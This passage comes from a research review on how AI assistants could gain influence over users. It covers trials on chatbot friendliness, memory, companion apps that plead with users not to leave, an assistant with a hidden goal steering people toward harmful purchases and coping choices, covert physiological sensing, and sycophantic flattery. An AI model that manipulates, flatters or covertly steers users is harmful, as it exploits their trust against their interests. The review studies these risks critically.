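|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first two studies | A personality trait to write for | No | Which advert seemed more effective |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Yes | Agreement with a proposition |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | The person's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other items | Yes | Agreement with policy statements |
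| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political background | Yes, for single messages | Views on immigration or schools |
| Jiang and colleagues | Background, traits, opinions and reasons | Yes | Size of opinion change in any direction |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or field of study, and hobbies | Yes | Confidence in experts, and a decision |

None of these experiments gave a model months of a person's real conversations and then measured how much it changed that person's attitudes. The personal details came from questionnaires, so the models had only what people chose to report. An assistant's notes may also include things users have forgotten saying and conclusions about them that they have never seen. Park and colleagues used people's real Reddit posts, and Monteiro and colleagues used real ChatGPT histories, but neither team had a chatbot try to persuade those people.

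The best-measured gain, under half a point, therefore applies to short conversations about British politics. It is good evidence that a basic user profile adds little there. I infer that the gain could be much larger when people are deciding about their own money or home, because their history supplies many of the relevant facts.

Researchers could test whether personal information strengthens a model's arguments by recruiting long-standing users who agree to share their saved notes. The model would try to persuade them about a decision that affects them, such as whether to move their savings. Researchers would randomly give it the participant's own notes, another user's notes or no notes. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the information needs to be accurate, or whether any personal detail makes a reply seem more convincing. If the true gain in persuasion were as small as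 in *Levers*, the experiment would need tens of thousands of people.

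## Testing what weeks of contact do to trust and influence

A company could give a new chatbot the woman's whole user profile in seconds, but she would still have no history with that chatbot. If two months of confiding in her assistant have made her more willing to take its advice, experiments in which people talk to an unfamiliar chatbot understate its influence over her. Researchers have run several trials lasting days or weeks, but most measured how close people felt to a chatbot and how much they relied on it, not whether it could then persuade them.

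### How confiding could turn into influence

The usual starting point is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. According to this theory, people grow close by telling each other more about themselves. Their conversations gain breadth as they cover more subjects, and depth as the details become more private. The woman's history with her assistant fits this pattern, since she began by asking it to shorten an email and ended up describing her debts and her quarrels at home.

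Such a relationship could give the assistant influence if telling it more makes her feel closer to it, closeness makes her rely on it, and reliance makes her give its advice more weight. Social penetration theory covers only the link between disclosure and closeness, so the other links need separate evidence. People sometimes tell strangers their secrets without wanting financial advice from them. Causation may also run the other way, because someone who already relies on an assistant has more reason to tell it things.

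Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe two early studies that disagreed about whether people grow closer to a chatbot over time. In one, 28 new users of Replika, a companion chatbot, gradually formed relationships with it over 12 weeks, much as the theory predicts. In the other, researchers asked 118 people to get to know an older chatbot, Mitsuku, in seven short conversations over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less as time went on. The Replika users had chosen their chatbot, which may explain part of the difference.

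### Four weeks with a friendly or a distant chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far. In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. The researchers randomly varied how friendly the chatbot was, whether it had memory of earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or debated government policy.

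They controlled friendliness by changing the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The researchers used thousands of pairs of friendly and distant replies to find one list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes friendly replies more likely when software adds it to the activations in a middle layer:

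**new activations = original activations + setting × steering vector**

The trial used five settings. At +1, the most relationship-seeking setting, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed signs of interest in its bond with the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 the model was unchanged. The trial steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be friendly, because participants could have undone an instruction by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the behaviour of models with only written instructions by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, but barely changed the steered model.

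Raising the vector's setting also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. People with friendlier chatbots therefore probably had more sycophantic ones too, and it's unclear from the trial whether they were responding to the friendliness or the sycophancy.

The main comparison is between the two positive settings and the two negative ones, so it compares a friendly chatbot with an unusually distant one, not with an ordinary assistant. The table gives the differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

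| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Found it engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Liked it | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable telling it personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
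| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking chatbots also raised separation distress by 6.0 points. The researchers measured this by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations had finished.

Reliance depended more on what people talked about than on how friendly the chatbot was, which counts against the idea that closeness produces reliance. Friendliness made people feel much better understood but had only a small effect on how much they relied on the chatbot. Emotional topics showed the reverse pattern, and their effect on reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

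Part of this may come from the questions used to measure reliance, which asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who has spent the week discussing a difficult sister has far more reason to do these things than someone who has been debating rail policy. But the woman has the same reason to rely on her assistant, since their conversations are mostly about problems she has to act on.

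Memory had much less effect. People noticed it, rating the chatbot's apparent memory of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it moved people only 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the distant ones, so a friendly manner can apparently make people feel that a chatbot knows them even when it has stored nothing about them.

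### The most effective dose, and the split between liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of friendliness, from −1 to +1, which let them draw a dose-response curve showing how the effect changes with the dose. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were highest at around +0.5 and lower at +1. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that claims a life story or gushes with emotion puts people off, much as an almost-human robot face does. The exact peak is uncertain because they fitted a smooth curve to only five points.

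They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as friendly as a setting of +0.28, and ratings had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If that continued, typical assistants in 2026 could be close to the peak. The same moderate setting produced the most engagement and the most attachment, so a company that chose the version its users found most engaging would probably also choose the one they became most attached to.

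The appeal of friendliness faded, however. People found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had gradually come to find the friendly chatbots less engaging and the distant ones more so. A company that tests replies only on first impressions, as developers commonly do when they train models on people's ratings, will overestimate how much users want a friendly chatbot.

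Research on addiction separates liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine that is no longer fun. Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split. As the friendly chatbots became less engaging, people's sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased. It rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the more relationship-seeking settings. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

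For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, or for every 11 if those people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this evidence. The study measured wanting with one question about sadness, asked four times, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The main classification also used only the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. But there is some behavioural evidence of attachment. When the trial ended, people could leave at once or stay unpaid to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice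 as high as in a separate group who had talked with it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

This attachment came with no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

The trial also found that weeks of contact can change what people believe, at least when the belief is about the chatbot itself. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people's answers were about 5 points more favourable to the idea that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. The conversations weren't set up to argue for AI consciousness, although the friendlier chatbots did talk as if they had feelings.

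### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that mainly varied what personal information a chatbot had about its users. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions. Another group's received a profile based on a questionnaire that took about 26 minutes and covered personality, values, work, hobbies and major life events. The control group's chatbot received neither.

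People felt closer to the chatbot with every session, and found it more competent and useful. But closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, with average ratings of 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire profile. As in the four-week trial, being remembered by the chatbot added little to how close people felt.

People felt closer to the chatbot over five days in the DeepMind trial, but less understood over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Both findings may be right if people warm to a chatbot in the first few days and the feeling then fades. Kirk and colleagues first asked about attachment after the fifth conversation, which is when the DeepMind trial ended, so they would have missed any early growth. The results may also differ because the trials used different questions and topics.

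People also shared more personal details as the sessions went on. Software counted these details and found an increase of about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Across the five sessions, the memory group averaged 3.34 details per session and the control group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group didn't report more intimate conversations, so they may have been telling the chatbot more without noticing.

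The increase over time may be due more to the topics than to trust. Participants seem to have discussed the topics in a set order, which began with the qualities of a healthy relationship and ended with an old hurt and a difficult conversation they needed to have. Most people would disclose more about an old hurt, whatever they thought of the chatbot. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because everyone discussed the same topics.

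### Whether people accepted more of the advice

The DeepMind trial tested over-reliance by having a chatbot suggest new uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Participants believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. If memory had made people careless, the memory group should have accepted more of the impossible ideas, but there was no detectable difference.

The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more than the control group from among the plausible ideas, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. This means the average person in the memory group would accept more plausible ideas than about 57% of the control group. This was one of many exploratory results, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the number of tests. If the effect is real, people who feel known by a chatbot may be more willing to accept its advice when it sounds reasonable,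 while still rejecting nonsense. That would matter for the loan, because borrowing £3,000 for a deposit sounds reasonable.

After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less likely than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may have found it intrusive that the chatbot knew so much about them so soon. That could explain the result for the group with questionnaire profiles, but the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the chatbots' instructions may have caused the difference. Unlike the control chatbot, both personalised chatbots had long instructions on how to tailor their replies, including that very few should be generic.

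Willingness to follow the advice then rose in every group, and the questionnaire group made up about half of its deficit by the fifth day. If the trial had stopped after one session, researchers would have concluded that personalisation makes people resist advice. Researchers could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the information by giving every chatbot the same instructions but giving some of them another person's details.

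### Preferring AI to people

An assistant may also gain influence if the woman stops asking anyone else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a 28-day trial carried out with OpenAI. People used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, they answered separate questions about whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose a human.

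Across the 981 people in the analysis, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The effect depended on what people talked about:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
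| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Every group used a chatbot, but the non-personal group serves as an active control. That group's preferences hardly changed, so a month of using ChatGPT was not enough by itself to make people want to confide in an AI.

Before the trial, people in the personal group were already 11 points more likely to choose an AI than people in the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many dropped out, missed daily tasks or left surveys incomplete. These losses may have left different kinds of people in each group. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, which helps but can't remove every difference between the groups.

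A single short conversation may be enough to change these preferences. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The effect held for people who had originally wanted a human. However, the experiments offered only strangers as the human alternative, whereas the woman's alternative is her sister.

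Similarly, after five days in the DeepMind trial, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but people in the questionnaire group did not. The researchers speculate that a chatbot drawing on a large file of facts seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a friend.

Guingrich and Graziano ran a trial with the companion chatbot Replika and found much less change. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day, and 155 finished the 21 days. Replika had no detectable overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group and 62% of the word-game group said they had continued their activity after the trial.

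This is useful evidence against the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot will hook almost anyone. But the researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which discouraged the deep disclosure that is supposed to create a bond. They also assigned the companion to people who, for the most part, were presumably not looking for one. People who seek one out may respond quite differently.

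### Whether a trusted assistant is more persuasive

The last question is whether trust makes people easier to persuade, and the best evidence comes from conversations within a single sitting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. For the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's own answer.

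On the fifth question, the AI that had been right four times persuaded 95% of its students, compared with 61% for the one that had been wrong four times. A good record also made it easier to mislead people. Among the 24 students whose reliable AI then argued for a wrong answer, 96% accepted it, compared with 71% of the 21 students whose AI had been right half the time. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose, for each student, a fifth question that the student felt unsure about.

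Later experiments showed that the track record mattered only when people could check it. Over the whole series, people who were given the right answers sided with a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the inaccurate AI did at least as well. People can recognise a bad adviser once they see how its advice turned out, but with a personal decision like the woman's loan, that may take years.

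Jones and colleagues also found that trust in the accurate AI tended to be high from the start rather than building gradually, and that it fell when people saw evidence of mistakes. This suggests that an assistant may not need weeks to earn influence, because many people may give it most of their trust on the first day. Long use would then be dangerous less because trust grows than because there are more chances to exploit it.

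Other evidence shows only a correlation between trust and persuasion. In the Harborview experiment, an assistant argued against expert advice on a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but warmth and references to people's backgrounds did not increase persuasion by increasing trust. Some people may trust and agree with chatbots more than others do.

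*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed false news stories with an AI over a month. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of their conversational behaviour, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The increase may be a sign of over-reliance, but people have good reason to agree more often with an AI that usually helps them spot false stories.

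*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), the Italian study of four weekly conversations, comes closest to testing a month of repeated persuasion. Its public data include a measure of trust in language models taken before every conversation, so other researchers can check whether people who came to trust the models more also reported being persuaded more. But the study didn't vary the models' friendliness, and it was set up as a debate, unlike the start of most friendships. Each person discussed the same public issue with the same model every week, the website encouraged them to challenge the model, and the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their opening arguments.

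### The experiment that would measure it

These studies don't compare a deliberate attempt to persuade someone after a bond has formed with the same attempt by a chatbot that is new to that person, though that comparison matters most for the loan. Kirk and colleagues have already collected some of the relevant data. Each week, their chatbots talked with participants about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political group, the chatbot argued for a policy in every conversation, and participants rated their support for it before and after. The researchers left the results on influence for a separate paper.

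Those results could show whether a relationship-seeking chatbot becomes more persuasive between the first week and the fourth. They would be less useful for separating the effect of the bond from the effect of a warm tone, because the friendly chatbots also used a warm tone while persuading. That tone might persuade people equally well coming from a chatbot they had just met.

A cleaner design would have two stages. For four weeks, everyone would talk with an assistant about their own lives. Half would have a moderately relationship-seeking assistant and half a plain one, with the same memory and the same number of sessions. Then everyone would rate their views on a new subject, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of three final conversations:

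- their usual assistant argues for a position
- a new assistant, with a different name and no shared history, makes the same case
- their usual assistant talks about something unrelated, as an active control

In the two persuasive conversations, the assistants would use the same arguments, tone and length, and neither would bring up personal information. The main result would be:

**added effect of the relationship = change with the usual assistant − change with the new assistant**

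If four weeks of contact made assistants more persuasive by the same amount in both halves of the trial, ordinary familiarity would be enough to explain the increase. A larger increase among people with the friendly assistant would point to attachment. Contact could also make assistants less persuasive, if people learned to discount their assistant's opinions. The researchers should measure views again some months later, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single conversation fades.

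The trial would need about 700 people per group to detect a 3-point difference between the usual assistant and a new one. To detect whether friendliness changes that difference by 3 points, it would need about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 people in all, not counting the control groups. That is nearly three times as many as began the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The new trial would have to recruit still more to allow for dropout over the four weeks.

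A cheaper version would recruit people who have used an assistant for a year or more, and randomly assign each person to hear the argument from that assistant or a new one. This would test relationships that already exist, but it couldn't separate the effects of friendliness from those of good advice or habit.

### What researchers could ethically do

The design depends on people not knowing in advance when their assistant will try to persuade them. Jones and colleagues handled a similar problem by telling students at the start that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. At the end, they revealed that the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave each student a list of the correct answers.

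Misleading participants and explaining the study afterward works well for physics puzzles discussed for a few minutes. It is harder to justify when someone has spent a month talking about their marriage. Participants could be hurt to learn that the friendly assistant was preparing them for a persuasion test, especially those who had become most attached to it. A correction may also fail to undo the change in their views, so the researchers would need to measure those views again after explaining the study.

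Future trials could copy some safeguards from those run so far. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to end any conversation and alert the researchers, provided educational material every week, and at the end explained the study and gave advice on relationships with AI. Participants used the button only for technical faults. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot and changed the chatbot's instructions after noticing that it sometimes made conversations more emotional than necessary. Once participants learned what the trial was for, they could have their data deleted.

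Even with these safeguards, the persuasion would have to be mild. The assistant could argue accurately for one of two reputable charities, or for one way of spending a small bonus, but no ethics committee should let it push a participant into debt. Researchers would probably also exclude people in acute distress. The experiment could then show whether a relationship makes an assistant more persuasive about a £5 choice among people who are coping reasonably well. Researchers would still have to guess whether the result applies to someone considering a £3,000 loan at one in the morning.

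## Testing appeals to emotion and attachment

Testing the late-night loan pitch on someone in real distress would be unethical, so researchers have tested the kinds of emotional appeal it uses in safer situations, such as saying goodbye to a chatbot, choosing a fitness tracker or discussing an old quarrel. The pitch could use the woman's emotions in three ways, and each would produce a different result.

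The assistant could send an emotional message that would appeal to almost anyone, such as a description of waking up in a quiet flat with nobody arguing in the kitchen. To test its effect, researchers would give some people that description and others the same facts in plain words, then compare how many in each group wanted the loan.

It could also fit the message to her present mood. If she has just written about a quarrel, it might bring up the flat straight away, or leave out the repayment figures and try to soothe her. This tactic's effect would show in decisions that depend on the moment, such as agreeing at one in the morning to an offer she would turn down after a night's sleep.

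Or the chatbot could appeal to her attachment to it by saying, "I'll be so worried about you if you stay there." If this works, she will go along with the suggestion even though her opinion of the loan hasn't improved, and the same words will have less effect from a chatbot she has never used.

Describing the quiet flat requires no knowledge of her. Emotional targeting means choosing what to say, or when to say it, to suit a person's feelings or attachment, such as by fitting a message to her mood.

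### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

The most direct test of attachment pressure concerns the end of a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. People said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 11.8% of those from an earlier laboratory study. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye. A goodbye gives the app a signal that the user is about to leave, which matters to a company that earns money from adverts or subscriptions.

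The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to the goodbye emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, but none of Flourish's. The average for the other five apps was 37.4%.

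About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Roughly a fifth implied that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left, and another fifth pressed the user for an answer. About 16% hinted at something the user would miss, and in 13% the chatbot described holding the user back.

The count includes some mild remarks, such as "You're leaving already?", which many hosts say to guests. It also doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a clingy reply may come from how a user wrote the character. Flourish's record shows that a companion app can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to tell whether its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

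To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly assigned message, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They didn't know that they would get a small bonus for staying. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

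| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: it complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: they were just getting to know each other | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
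| Neediness: it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People sent more than 15 times as many messages after the reply about "one more thing" as after the neutral farewell. They sent almost nothing after the neutral farewell, so the gain was about three messages and 80 seconds. Anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing also had to write back, so a better comparison might have been an unemotional question, such as whether the person had remembered their keys.

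The needy reply, the clearest case of attachment pressure, had the smallest effect, keeping people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral farewell. But few people had much attachment to exploit after 15 minutes with Jessie.

Many of the people who kept writing were still trying to leave. In 250 of the continued conversations, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% were polite about it. When the chatbot described grabbing one participant's arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

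People's ratings of how they had felt suggest why they stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages in every manipulative group but not the extra time, which fits people telling the chatbot off and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings are only a rough guide to why they kept talking.

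Neediness raised the intention to quit by 24 points and restraint raised it by 28, so a company that used either could lose customers. Fear of missing out did not raise it, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would probably choose it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), the announcement of a talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity keeps people in the chat less when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, which may give them some natural protection.

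In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that the tactic doesn't need a relationship. That seems right for appeals to curiosity, but the experiment didn't test needy goodbyes, and ten more minutes is hardly enough to form a bond. It would be much better to compare a needy goodbye with a neutral one in a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, in which people grew sadder over four weeks about parting from a chatbot.

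### Harmful choices and a hidden goal

An appeal that keeps someone in a chat for another minute may not persuade them to borrow £3,000. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions instead. Its 233 participants each considered either three purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) or three emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

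Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that might not exist, one that broke the budget, and one with a low initial price and recurring fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options before and after talking with a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns. One version of the assistant was neutral. Another had a hidden goal and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

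| Change in the top-rated option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues report the size of these differences as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

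**h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)**

For purchases with the hidden goal, this gives 1.80 − 1.12 = 0.68. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The result for emotional problems is also 0.68, despite a smaller gap in percentage points, because the formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. The paper's abstract has different figures for purchases, 35.8% and 62.3%, but only the table's figures produce the reported effect size.

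The count of harmful changes includes people who moved from one bad option to another, so it overstates how many gave up a good choice. Each person also made three decisions, so the 699 decisions are less informative than single decisions from 699 people would be. Even so, the gaps are too large to attribute to chance.

It is less clear that emotion had much to do with the harmful changes. The neutral and manipulative assistants had different goals, and dishonesty can do a lot of harm without any appeal to feelings. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made no detectable difference to the number of harmful changes. This doesn't show that emotional tactics are useless, because the manipulative assistant without the list was also told to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities, and all three versions had the person's personality scores.

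When the assistant had the list, it rarely tried to make people feel guilty. Its most common tactic was pleasure induction, or making an option seem enjoyable. It used this in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases.

The results call for caution mainly because the choices were hypothetical. Participants played a user with a prepared question, the products had no brand names, and nobody spent any money or had to live with the quarrel afterwards. People may give in more easily when nothing is at stake, so the results may exaggerate the danger. They may also understate it, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, excluded people with current physical or mental illnesses, some of whom may be easier to manipulate. For the woman's loan, the experiment shows that an assistant with a bad goal can make a poor offer look attractive, but we can't tell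 from it how often she would sign.

### A chatbot that reads the body

An assistant usually has to guess a person's mood from their words. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave an assistant bodily signals as well. Twenty-four people each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held, while a virtual reality headset measured their heart rate and pupil size.

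In two of the conversations, the model received figures for how much these signals had varied during the person's latest turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. These ratings measure how persuasive the chatbots felt, not whether they changed anyone's mind. One participant said the chatbot's points were quite valid but hadn't changed a strong opinion.

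Before and after each conversation, the researchers also asked people how much they agreed with the topic. Over the whole session, sensing moved them an extra 0.57 points on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's position, or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error from 1 to 18. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

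After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in how persuasive the chatbot felt shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Its effect on attitudes did not clearly change, though 24 people are too few to rule out a change. The disclosure always came at the same point in the session, so boredom or practice at arguing with a chatbot may have caused some of the drop.

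The chatbot may not have understood anyone's feelings, since a heart can speed up from anger, interest or the effort of speaking. In a pilot test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the chatbot had both the signals and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals therefore changed what it wrote, whether or not it interpreted them correctly. In the main study it became more assertive, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, and the assertiveness alone might explain the result. Giving the chatbot another participant's signals would show whether accuracy matters.

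I think this is the most interesting evidence that a model could gain influence by responding to someone's state, but it comes from one small study, which shouldn't be used by companies as a guide or by critics as proof. The study also tested only the wording of replies, not their timing.

### Flattery during a real quarrel

To flatter someone, a model needs only some idea of what they would like to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on personal conflict. The researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed what half of the participants had done and disapproved of what the others had done. The researchers deliberately sought out ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, where people might still change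 their minds (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

People who talked with the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. On a scale from 0 to 100, these gaps would be about 17 and 8 points. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

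In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects on how right people felt were larger, at about 1.5 and 2 points. People's judgements about the dispute depended on whether the reply took their side. A warm, human style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people may have become more certain partly because the replies left it out.

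But these experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could have arisen because the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves, rather than because the flattering one made them surer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this problem in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants had either 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. The conversations were about situations in which they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

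The flattering chatbot left people surer of their views than the challenging one did, but no surer than the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single flattering conversation about a conflict blamed the other person no more than those who had a neutral conversation. So much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from disapproving replies rather than flattering ones. This is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement. If that also happened in the longer trial, its neutral group was mildly flattered too.

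Flattery didn't make people more certain, but it had other effects that could help a persuader. People felt more understood by the flattering chatbot than by the others, and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The chatbot had these effects even though it kept no memory between conversations.

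When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but weren't especially likely to say that its advice was the most useful. Someone like the woman, who already half wants to move out, might keep going back to a flattering assistant and follow its suggestion, even if it doesn't change her opinion of her partner.

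### Longer conversations, different choices or new beliefs

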